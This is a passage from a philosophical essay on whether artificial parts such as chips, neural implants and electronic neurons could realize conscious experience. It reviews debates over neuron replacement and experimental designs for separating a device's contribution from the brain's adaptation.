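This example shows that duplication would be hard, but not that it is impossible, because a chip could in principle run a model of the neuron's metabolism and fire accordingly. It would be difficult to do this quickly enough in a tiny space. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing. She argues that limits on time and space can rule out a simulation that is possible in theory.

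In their 2026 draft *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel defend substrate flexibility but grant that the sceptics are probably right about exact duplicates. Many changes in a cell build up over time without immediately making it fire, and a chip that only copied the neuron's firing would miss them until they affected that firing. They conclude that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron so precisely.

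Chalmers had already answered this objection in 1995. He replied that if silicon can't do what neurons do, then silicon duplicates are impossible, but this doesn't affect his principle, which is only about duplicates. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. Mogensen notes that it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the required organisation.

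The reply preserves the principle but makes it much less interesting. If no silicon duplicate can exist, knowing that such a duplicate would be conscious doesn't tell us whether anything made of silicon could be. The principle would still explain that the material matters because it limits what a part can do. But it wouldn't help someone decide whether to accept a chip in her visual cortex.

### What if the copy were perfect?

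Even if engineers solved all these problems, Ned Block would still object that the argument begs the question. He thinks chips might be unable to simulate, in real time and in a small space, some of the ways neurons communicate, but he is willing to suppose that they work perfectly. If experience depends on the material, then replacing the material may change the experience even though the person's behaviour stays the same. The unchanged behaviour can't rule this out, because the dispute is about whether experience could change while behaviour stays the same.

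Chalmers argues that experience would stay the same, because otherwise Joe, a rational person, would be completely wrong about what he was experiencing. Chalmers says this never seems to happen to people whose minds are working normally. He sets aside people who are blind but insist that they can see, because their reasoning is impaired in a way that Joe's isn't.

But everyone we know to be a good judge of their own experience has a living brain. Someone who sides with Block can say that neurons normally make people's judgements match their experience, and that replacing neurons with chips might break this link without affecting the person's reasoning. Anyone who insists that Joe must be a good judge because his brain is organised normally is assuming that organisation is what makes judgement match experience, which is very close to the conclusion Chalmers wants to reach.

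The version with a switch has the same weakness. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), Schwitzgebel argues that introspection could miss a real change if the signals it received stayed the same. He and Udell later pressed a more developed form of this objection against Schneider's chip test. Seth adds that a change in experience doesn't always bring an experience of change, citing research on people who fail to notice changes in a scene. That research is weaker support, because people often miss such changes when their attention is elsewhere, whereas Chalmers's subject is attending closely.

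So Block's charge seems right if we treat the thought experiment as independent evidence for functionalism. It seems less damaging to the more modest claim that denying functionalism has an unwelcome consequence. Anyone who thinks the material matters in its own right must accept that a person could be deeply wrong about his own experience while his brain functioned perfectly. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees with Block but also finds this consequence troubling, which is why his more basic reply is to deny that the chips would work in exactly the same way.

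A chip that learned just as a neuron does would answer Godfrey-Smith's objection but not Block's. Block has suggested that consciousness might depend on the way nervous systems continually switch between electrical and chemical signals. Godfrey-Smith suspects that brains work this way partly because experience can easily modify chemical synapses. If he is right, learning helps explain why brains switch between the two kinds of signal, but a chip might learn perfectly well by some other means, without this switching.

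### Learning as one more function

Functionalists can accept everything in the worked example. A learning rule is as much a part of what a neuron does as a response rule, so an artificial part that replaces the neuron should have both. On this view, plasticity shows that the early descriptions of the chips were incomplete and should have a learning rule added.

This reply is sound, and Godfrey-Smith himself says that his position can be expressed as a kind of functionalism on which the fine details of what living cells do matter more than philosophers have usually supposed. But fewer materials will qualify as functionalists add requirements, such as that a part respond to nitric oxide, match the timing of a neuron's protective firing and undergo the same silent internal changes. Cao accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards the view that only biological systems have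 minds, which many people became functionalists to avoid.

How serious this is depends partly on how much engineers can reproduce. Neuromorphic chips are electronic circuits with physical "neurons" and "synapses" that work in some ways like the brain's. *Duplicating the Brain* cites a 1991 analogue circuit by Mahowald and Douglas that had some of the functional characteristics of a biological neuron. Some later chips can also learn. Intel's Loihi, for example, lets researchers program rules by which its synapses change with activity.

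These chips show that silicon can learn from its own activity, but not that it can learn as neurons do. In the worked example, a chip could follow a sensible rule for strengthening its synapses and still end up at 20 when the living synapse was at 15. *Duplicating the Brain* makes the related point that the intuitive idea of "building physical brains" is too imprecise to decide whether such a chip duplicates anything, because it doesn't specify which features a duplicate must share.

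Seth also responds that the more a chip resembles a brain, the more its function may depend on what it is made of. He describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some worked only because of where their components were in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. This is evidence against the idea that the material doesn't matter. But Thompson's chips were still silicon, so a function can depend closely on its material without the material being alive. Godfrey-Smith doesn't rule out a conscious artificial system. He thinks it would need something physically like the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms, but might not have to be alive.

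### Does the copy have to be exact?

Functionalists could instead deny that consciousness requires an exact copy. Chalmers has argued that neurons are noisy, so a neuron could respond in a range of ways in the same circumstances. An artificial part only has to respond within that range, because the neuron itself can't reliably do better.

Godfrey-Smith replies that this works for a single response but not over time. Neurons change as a result of what they do, so small differences in their responses will affect how they respond later, and the differences will compound.

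Whether such errors compound depends on the learning rule. Suppose the weight of an imperfect copy of the invented synapse grows by 0.11 instead of 0.1 on days when the chemical is present. After five such days its output is 15.5 instead of 15, and after fifty it is 65 instead of 60, so the error keeps growing. But if the weight can't rise above 2, both synapses reach an output of 20 after ten such days, and the error disappears. Real neurons have mechanisms that keep their activity within bounds, and Cao quotes Chirimuuta's observation that biological systems maintain what they do despite constant disturbance. Some differences between a chip and a neuron might therefore correct themselves, but others wouldn't, especially if they affected which things a person learned.

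Researchers may be able to find out which details matter. Seth describes new measures of whether a system's fine details help to predict its larger-scale behaviour better than the larger-scale facts alone. If some details of a brain circuit didn't improve the prediction, an artificial part could presumably leave them out without changing how the circuit worked. Such a result would help answer Godfrey-Smith and Cao, but not Block, who doubts that experience must stay the same if the circuit works exactly as before.

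Pober and Schwitzgebel think the debate has focused too narrowly on human brains. They grant that humanlike consciousness may need something very like a human brain, but deny that this tells us much about consciousness in general, since intelligent aliens with a different chemistry might have experiences unlike ours. Block, by contrast, argues in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" that similarity to humans is our only good enough reason for attributing consciousness to anything else. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober would assume that current ones can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is more open to the possibility.

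Even if other kinds of experience are possible in other materials, that doesn't help much with neuroprostheses. A patient who needs part of her visual cortex replaced wants to go on seeing as a human being does.

For her, the best evidence that a copy needn't be exact may be the implants people already have, which are far from duplicates but still let them hear or see something. But these devices can be crude partly because the brain adapts to them. A patient with one imperfect chip in the cortex would have billions of neurons that could adjust to its faults. If surgeons kept replacing tissue with fixed chips, the number of faults would grow while fewer neurons remained to adjust to them. At some point the artificial parts would have to adapt to each other. They might not have to follow the same learning rules as neurons, but chips that couldn't change at all would probably fail long before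 the last neuron was replaced.

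## Which experiments could separate the device's work from the brain's adaptation?

Philosophers of neuroscience have worked out much of the method for such an experiment while studying a different question, whether connecting a device to a nervous system can reveal how that system works without it.

### What can a hybrid show about a brain?

*Simulation experiments in bionics* (Datteri, 2009) discusses an experiment on lampreys, eel-like fish that hold themselves upright in turbulent water. A lamprey's reticular neurons send commands to its spinal cord, and its body rolls in response. In 2000, Zelenin and colleagues tested a hypothesised rule relating these neurons' firing to the angle of roll. They fixed a lamprey to a motorised platform and blocked the natural pathway. A computer read the neurons' firing and turned the platform by the amount the rule specified. When the researchers tipped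 the lamprey, the platform, driven by the lamprey's own commands, turned it upright again, so they concluded that the rule was correct. In a mathematical model by Kozlov, Aurell and Orlovsky, based on experiments of this kind, the commands also carried enough information to keep the body stable.

Datteri argued that such a conclusion is safe only under three conditions, which Chirimuuta quotes in full. In plainer words:

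1. The interface doesn't disturb the nervous system in uncontrolled ways.
2. The hybrid and the natural animal are identical except for the replaced part.
3. The device follows the rule that the hypothesis attributes to the part it replaces.

An invented example shows why the animal must not adapt before the test. Suppose the natural pathway turns each unit of firing into 2 degrees of roll, but the researchers build the device believing it is 1 degree. They tip the lamprey by 20 degrees, its neurons fire 10 units, and the platform corrects only half the tilt. If they test the animal straight away, they will see that their rule is wrong. After a week of practice, the lamprey may have learned to fire 20 units, and the platform will then correct the whole tilt, making the wrong rule look right. In the real experiment, the lamprey had no training and the researchers observed it right after connecting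 the device, so it probably hadn't adapted much, as Datteri points out in *The epistemic value of brain-machine systems for the study of the brain* (2016).

Carl Craver (2010) was also sceptical, because a prosthesis can do a job well without doing it the way the body does. He distinguished three standards. A device has *affordance validity* if it can stand in for the missing part well enough for the larger system to work. It has *phenomenal validity* if it turns inputs into outputs much as the missing part did, and *mechanistic validity* if its inner workings resemble the original's. A runner's prosthetic leg has affordance validity, but it doesn't work like a leg made of muscle and bone. Because many mechanisms can do the same job, Craver concluded that a working prosthesis is no better than an ordinary model at showing which mechanism the brain uses, a limitation he called "a mild epistemic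 curse for basic researchers".

Datteri accepts the logic but thinks Craver's conclusion is too pessimistic. The lamprey's platform took its input from the same neurons that normally make the animal roll, so its success was good evidence about how the missing pathway turned inputs into outputs. A device that fails can also give researchers a reason to rule out the mechanism they built into it.

Chirimuuta thinks the second condition, the no-plasticity constraint, would rule out much ordinary neuroscience too. In a typical vision experiment, volunteers practise detecting faint patterns until they stop improving, before the researcher records their brain activity. By then, their brains have changed slightly since they arrived at the laboratory. A slice of brain tissue in a dish may also behave differently from how it did inside the animal.

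Chirimuuta also argues that some discoveries still hold when the brain adapts to the device, and that a few depend on that adaptation. Carmena and colleagues (2003) trained monkeys to move a cursor with a pole, then disconnected the pole and used signals from electrodes in the brain to control the cursor. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire most strongly for movements in one direction. This preference weakened as soon as the monkeys switched to brain control, even though at first they were still moving their arms, and it strengthened again as they improved. The researchers inferred from these changes that the neurons encode the abstract goal of a movement as well as feedback from the arm. Chirimuuta says that a model has *organisational validity* if it captures principles like this one, which hold even when individual circuits change.

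In his 2016 reply, Datteri says that Chirimuuta has applied his condition to experiments it wasn't meant for. The lamprey experiment was about the part the device replaced, whereas Carmena's conclusion about abstract goals was about the living tissue connected to the device. Researchers have to assume that the rest of the animal stayed the same only if they want to learn about the replaced part by comparing how the hybrid and the natural animal perform. This seems to settle most of the dispute. Chirimuuta is right that plasticity needn't spoil research with implants, but Datteri is right that it can spoil an inference from a device's success to what the missing part did.

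### Which standard must a claim about substrate meet?

The claim that artificial parts can carry conscious function is about what the replacement itself does, so the brain's adaptation could undermine the evidence for it, as it could in the lamprey experiment.

Organisational validity is of little help here. For example, researchers working with motor implants have inferred that it takes about 50 neurons to control a robotic arm accurately, although other groups have managed with fewer. We could learn something from either figure about how living neurons divide a task, but not whether an artificial part could replace them in producing an experience.

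The problem Craver identifies, that a device can have phenomenal validity without mechanistic validity, is an advantage for someone arguing for substrate independence. She needs a device that does the same job as the original by a different mechanism, because a device that copied the original in every respect would not be a case of multiple realization. But the job must be one that realizes experience, and the jobs that current implants do seem only to cause it.

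Datteri's condition is also stricter than a researcher needs. The brain can change over a year, provided that she compares the same brain with and without the device on the same afternoon, because everything it has learned is then present in both conditions. A good experiment therefore has to control for adaptation, by preventing or measuring it, and has to involve the right kind of part. Most available designs can only control for adaptation.

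### Testing before the brain can learn

The simplest design copies the lamprey experiment and tests people in the first minutes after activation.

Implant research already provides partial examples. The glockenspiel remark, the first-day results of Carlyon's listeners and some PRIMA users' ability to read letters soon after activation suggest the devices deliver usable information from the start.

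A proper test would need more control than the first appointment usually allows, because clinicians spend much of that session adjusting stimulation levels while the patient is already learning. Researchers could instead set the levels with one group of electrodes and test the patient on another group she had never heard. They could include trials in which no electrode fired, to check that she wasn't reporting sounds because she expected them. Giving her no feedback would slow her learning but not prevent it.

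If the patient succeeds, her brain needed little or no training with the device. But her earlier hearing had already trained it, so a stricter test would use adults deaf since birth. If they heard even a formless noise at switch-on, some experience of sound would require neither practice with the implant nor earlier hearing.

If she fails, it is much harder to say why. The device might be delivering nothing useful, or it might be delivering a good signal that her brain can't yet read. When Carmena's monkeys switched from the pole to brain control, their performance dropped suddenly, even though the decoder (the program that turned their brain activity into cursor movements) had just predicted their hand movements with reasonable accuracy. They improved with practice, so a researcher who tested only the first few trials would have underestimated what the device could do.

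### Switching off after learning

The opposite approach is to let the brain learn without a time limit and then turn the device off, as Glennon's group did with their rats. This is the best way to find a part that contributes nothing.

Activity just after a device is switched off can reveal how the brain adapted to it, as well as what function is lost. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, connected a simulated neuron to a small circuit in a lobster that produces a regular rhythm. They used a dynamic clamp, which lets a computer exchange signals with a living cell as though a synapse joined them. With suitable connections, the simulated neuron slowed the rhythm. Over the following hours, the living cells reacted by speeding it up, and this reaction reversed after the researchers disconnected the simulated neuron.

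With some invented numbers, the logic of the measurement is easy to follow. Suppose the rhythm runs at 60 cycles a minute:

| | Cycles per minute |
|---|---|
| Before connection | 60 |
| Just after connection | 50 |
| Several hours later | 56 |
| Just after disconnection | 66 |
| Several hours after that | 60 |

The living cells had no time to adapt during the sudden changes, 10 down and 10 up, so the simulated neuron caused those. The slow changes, 6 up and 6 down, came from the living cells adapting. A researcher who measured the rhythm only several hours after connection would think that the simulated neuron had slowed it by just 4 cycles.

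The sum is this neat because the two effects add. They don't add for someone who understands no speech without her implant, however much she has practised with it. But her adaptation might leave a trace in a sense that still works without the device. Castaldi looked for such a trace by scanning people with their retinal implants switched off. Researchers could run a similar test on people who have one hearing ear and an implant in the other. Participants would judge pitch through the hearing ear just before months of implant use, just after the device is switched off, and again some days later. If their judgments shifted over the months of use and the shift faded over the days without the device, that would show that the brain had adjusted to the implant. If there was no shift, the brain might still have learned to treat the two ears separately.

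Ideally the person wouldn't know when the device was off. A profoundly deaf listener would always notice the silence, but someone with a retinal implant might not notice the ​change if she often can't tell the implant's flashes from the lights she sees without it. For a chip deep in the cortex, an unannounced switch-off would be essential, since a patient who knew about it might perceive a loss only because she was looking for one.

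### Changing the settings

A researcher can also leave the device on and change its code. If a woman's brain has learned to associate the third electrode with a certain band of sound, assigning a different band to that electrode should immediately worsen her performance. Her recovery time then measures how fast her brain can relearn.

The nearest clinical example is the hybrid users whose pitch shifted again after their frequency maps changed. In monkey research, experimenters change the code on purpose. Datteri describes 2009 work in which Ganguly and Carmena shuffled a decoder's weights, knowing this would make it inaccurate, and studied how the brain adapted.

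A speech score reflects more than one kind of learning, and the pattern of loss and recovery could help to distinguish them. If the woman had mostly become better at guessing words from context, a modest change of code should have little lasting effect on her score, because context helps with any code she can partly understand. If she had learned the particular code, her score should fall sharply and recover slowly. Her clinician could then restore the old settings. If she did well with them at once, her brain would have kept the old code while learning the new one. If she had to relearn the old code, the new one would have replaced it.

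Changing the settings can also reveal a part of the device that does nothing, because performance should stay the same whatever that part's settings are. But some codes carry less information than others, so a person may do worse after a change because the signal is poorer, not because it is unfamiliar. A fair comparison would use two codes that beginners find equally easy, with half the participants starting on each.

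The main obstacle is ethical. Few patients would agree to lose the ability to follow conversation for several weeks so that researchers could time its return. Researchers could compromise by using the unfamiliar code for an hour a day in the laboratory, but the brain might then learn to switch between the two codes instead of replacing the old one.

### Letting the device do the learning

In most implant research, the device's code stays roughly fixed and the brain adapts. Motor researchers sometimes rely on this openly. Andrew Schwartz, whose laboratory trains monkeys to control robotic arms, told a journalist that it doesn't much matter exactly where the electrodes go, because the brain is so plastic. He said his algorithm doesn't match what the brain does, but the monkey's brain moves its signals closer to the algorithm.

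The device can instead adapt to the user. In a visual implant, a program called the encoder turns the camera's picture into pulses. In human-in-the-loop optimisation, the user compares the results of two encoder settings and picks the better one, and software uses that choice to decide which settings to try next. After many comparisons, the encoder should suit that user's electrodes and surviving cells. Clinicians did roughly this by hand for the patient whose cochlear implants they adjusted through pitch matching.

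Carmena's experiment had both kinds of learning, one after the other. While the monkeys still used the pole, the researchers trained the decoder to predict hand position, hand speed and grip force from brain recordings. Signals from 33 to 56 cells in the primary motor cortex were enough to predict all three. In the supplementary motor area, another region involved in movement, 16 to 19 cells were enough for position and speed but not for force. When the researchers disconnected the pole, the monkeys had to learn to work with the decoder.

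Researchers could give one group of people with visual implants an ordinary encoder and months of practice, and another group a few sessions in which the encoder adapted to them. If the second group soon saw as well as the first, much of the practice with ordinary encoders would have been compensating for poor encoding. That would weaken the case that the brain's learning supplies something essential to the experience, because software could have supplied it instead.

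Researchers can't stop the brain from adapting while they train the encoder, because each comparison also gives the user a little practice at seeing with the implant. To find out whether the encoder, the user or both improved, they could bring back the original encoder at the end of the last session. If the user did as badly with it as on the first day, the gain came from the new encoder. If she now did well with both encoders, she had learned too.

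The user might also prefer patterns that are easy to name or that her therapist has praised, even if they look no more like a doorway than the others. The software would then improve her answers without improving what she sees. Sighted volunteers could help check the method, because researchers can show them simulated phosphenes and compare the result with the original picture.

### Replacing a cell in a small circuit

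In all these tests, the device sits at the edge of the nervous system. To find out whether an artificial part can take over a function inside the nervous system, researchers need a circuit small enough to take apart.

In the California spiny lobster, 14 neurons control the rhythmic movements that pass food from the stomach towards the rest of the gut. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1999) announced that its researchers had connected an electronic neuron to this circuit, built from $7.50 worth of parts from an electronics shop. Removing some crucial living neurons disturbed the rhythm, and adding the electronic neuron restored it across the whole network. Members of the team published related work in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000).

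Although crude, the electronic neuron was a good enough copy, at least for this rhythm. The detailed working of each living cell involves hundreds of variables, but the researchers found that they had to control only three.

In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992) joined simulated neurons to living ones so that they could add "completely known elements" to a biological network. An experimenter who knows exactly what an artificial cell computes, and can alter one property at a time, can work out what the cell contributes far more precisely than a clinician can with a patient.

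Compensation is still possible with so few cells. *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network* (2002) reports that the spiny lobster's circuit normally needs chemical signals from elsewhere in the nervous system and falls silent when researchers cut the nerve that supplies them. In a crab with a similar circuit, the rhythm can return after such a loss without any artificial part. *Activity and neuromodulatory input contribute to the recovery of rhythmic output* examines how the cells' own activity and their earlier exposure to these chemicals affect the early stages of this recovery. So if a lobster's rhythm returned a day after an electronic neuron was added, the living cells might have restored it by themselves.

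Two controls would address this. The researchers could remove the same cells from a second lobster's circuit without replacing them, and they could repeatedly disconnect and reconnect the electronic neuron in the first lobster's circuit. If the rhythm recovered only in the first circuit, and faltered within seconds whenever the electronic neuron was disconnected, compensation would be a poor explanation for the recovery.

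The San Diego team planned to go on replacing the neurons one by one. If all 14 were electronic and the rhythm continued, no living cell would be left to account for it. The electronic cells would realize the rhythm as well as cause it, because the rhythm consists of cells firing in a certain order, and they would be the cells doing so.

The lobster's stomach circuit is the clearest case of an artificial part meeting the standard for realizing something. Everyone agrees on what the circuit's rhythm is, and an electrode can record all of it. Consciousness is a harder case because nobody has a comparable way to record an experience, and results from this circuit can't show whether there is one.

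### Measuring how far the brain can adapt

Researchers can find out how much the brain can adapt in a given time instead of trying to prevent adaptation. If a function returns faster than the brain could have learned to compensate, the device must be responsible for some of the recovery.

The best-known measurements come from an experiment that Patrick Sadtler and colleagues published in 2014. Monkeys moved a cursor by changing the activity of a group of neurons in the motor cortex. At the start of each session, the researchers recorded which patterns of activity the group normally produced. These patterns occupied only a small part of the space of conceivable ones, and the researchers call this part the intrinsic manifold.

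In a simple case with two neurons that always become more or less active together, plotting one's activity against the other's gives a rising line. A decoder that moves the cursor according to their combined activity uses patterns on that line. A decoder that needs the first neuron to be very active while the second is quiet uses a pattern far from the line, which the neurons may never have produced.

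The researchers then changed how brain activity moved the cursor. According to the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, the monkeys easily relearned the task if they could use patterns within the manifold in new ways, but learning was harder when they needed patterns outside it. Sadtler compared the change to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand, except that the mouse is inside the brain.

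These results don't apply directly to sensory implants, because the monkeys were learning to produce signals, while an implant user has to learn to interpret them. But researchers could run a similar experiment by recording how an animal's auditory cortex responds to sound, then deafening the animal and comparing how quickly it learns electrode codes that produce familiar patterns and codes that produce unfamiliar ones. Hight's group has already recorded responses to sounds and to an implant in the same rats. If training were much slower with the unfamiliar patterns, the speed of that training would give a rough limit on what adaptation could achieve in a week.

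The limit would be rough because a brain that can't learn something in one session might learn it in three months. It might also apply to artificial networks. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated networks performed worse after a change that took their activity outside the manifold than after one within it. If the monkeys' difficulty has the same cause, it comes from how a network is organised rather than from something particular to living tissue.

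### Joining an artificial hemisphere to a living one

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed the only experiment here that directly targets the realizer of consciousness. Each hemisphere of the brain processes the opposite side of the visual field. In some people with epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Roger Sperry studied such patients and thought they had two independent streams of consciousness. In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, Watanabe (2014) suggests building a candidate mechanism for visual consciousness into an artificial hemisphere and connecting it to a living one.

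Watanabe's laboratory page at the University of Tokyo describes an experiment in which a machine would replace one hemisphere of a person's brain and exchange signals with the other through an interface at the corpus callosum and two smaller fiber bundles. According to the page, if the person then experienced the machine's half of the visual field, a stream of visual consciousness must have arisen in the machine. In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) describes this as "seeing for ourselves".

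This goes further than any existing implant because the living brain would no longer have the visual cortex that normally processes that half of the scene. If the machine did nothing, that would also be fairly easy to notice, since losing a hemisphere usually leaves a person blind on one side.

Still, the conclusion doesn't follow. The machine might process the scene without any experience and send the results to the living hemisphere, which might then produce an experience of the whole scene. Watanabe wants the machine's connections to imitate the natural ones, which should make it harder for the machine to send the living hemisphere a finished picture. But after a year of receiving signals about the left side of the scene, the living hemisphere might have learned to see that side itself, much as an implant user's brain learns to interpret the device's signals.

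The researchers could check this by recording every signal the machine sends to the living hemisphere while the person looks at a scene. Later they would switch the machine off and play the recording back to the hemisphere. If the person saw the left side of the scene again, the experience would have required nothing from the machine except its signals. If she saw nothing, the result would be harder to interpret. Experience might have been taking place in the machine, or the living hemisphere might need input that responds to its own signals, which a recording can't provide.

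The evidence about split brains has also become less clear. The Psychologist reported findings from the journal *Brain* suggesting that the patients' consciousness remains unified. If one stream of consciousness can survive the cut, we can't assume that each hemisphere ordinarily has its own. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes research in which a small intact section of the corpus callosum was enough to keep the two halves fully integrated. This may help Watanabe, since the interface might not have to reproduce every fibre. It could equally help his critics, because it suggests that a narrow link can carry a great deal to the living hemisphere.

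The design also shares a weakness of Schneider's chip test, since a good enough unconscious machine would lead to the same report.

### What each design predicts

An artificial part could work from the start, work only after the brain has trained with it, or contribute nothing while living tissue performs the intended function. Experimental designs differ in which of these possibilities they can tell apart.

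| Design | Works from the start | Works only with a trained brain | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at switch-on | Some function at once, lost when the part is off | Little or no function at first | Any function is the same with the part off |
| Switch off after learning | Immediate loss | Immediate loss | No loss |
| Change the settings | Some function at once with any suitable code | Sharp drop, then slow recovery | No change |
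| Let the encoder learn | A better encoder helps at once | A better encoder helps only after practice | The encoder makes no difference |
| Replace a cell in a circuit | Normal rhythm on connection | Normal rhythm only after the living cells adjust | Rhythm recovers equally well with nothing in the cell's place |
| Measure the limits on learning | Function returns faster than the brain can learn | Function returns no faster than the brain can learn | Function returns at the same speed without the part |
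| Join an artificial hemisphere | The machine's half of the scene appears on connection | It appears after months and vanishes when the link is cut | It never appears, or remains when the link is cut |

Researchers would do best to test each part of the device twice in the same people, first when the device is switched on and later by switching that part off after the brain has had time to adapt, with the settings fixed in between. The later test alone can't show whether the part worked from the first day or needed a trained brain, because the person loses the function either way. Testing on the first day can show this, but a part that does nothing then might be useless or might only need time.

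Real implants often don't fit in a single column. A cochlear implant typically gives its user some sound from the start but intelligible speech only later, so it belongs in the first column for hearing sound and in the second for understanding speech.

### Causing an experience or realizing one

Most of these designs can show only that a part helps cause an experience, just as a battery or a telephone line does. Better timing and controls would make the results more reliable, but the results still would not be evidence about what the experience consists of.

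An experiment can bear on that question only if it puts the artificial part where experience plausibly takes place. The lobster method would do this if surgeons could apply it to a region in the neural correlate of some experience. They would replace cells there, suppress the living tissue, and check that the experience continued but stopped when they disconnected the part. A positive result would rule out an idle chip and most kinds of compensation. Neither this result nor Watanabe's test would rule out a chip that sends the right signals to other regions where the experience actually occurs.

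Evidence from dreams is much easier to get, and it counts against including a cochlear implant in the substrate of consciousness, as it does for the retina. Users generally take their processors off at night, so a woman who hears her parent's voice in a dream is hearing it without the processor. Someone who thinks the mind extends into equipment could reply that dreamed and waking hearing are realized by different physical systems, but they would then have to explain why the two can seem so alike.

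Researchers could leave a chip in the auditory cortex running on some nights and silence it on others, then wake the patient and ask what she had been dreaming. If her dreams contained voices only when the chip was running, it would be contributing to her experience without any outside sound to pass on, which no cochlear implant does. The chip might still be only a cause of the experience and not part of its substrate, since one part of the brain can trigger an experience that takes place in another.
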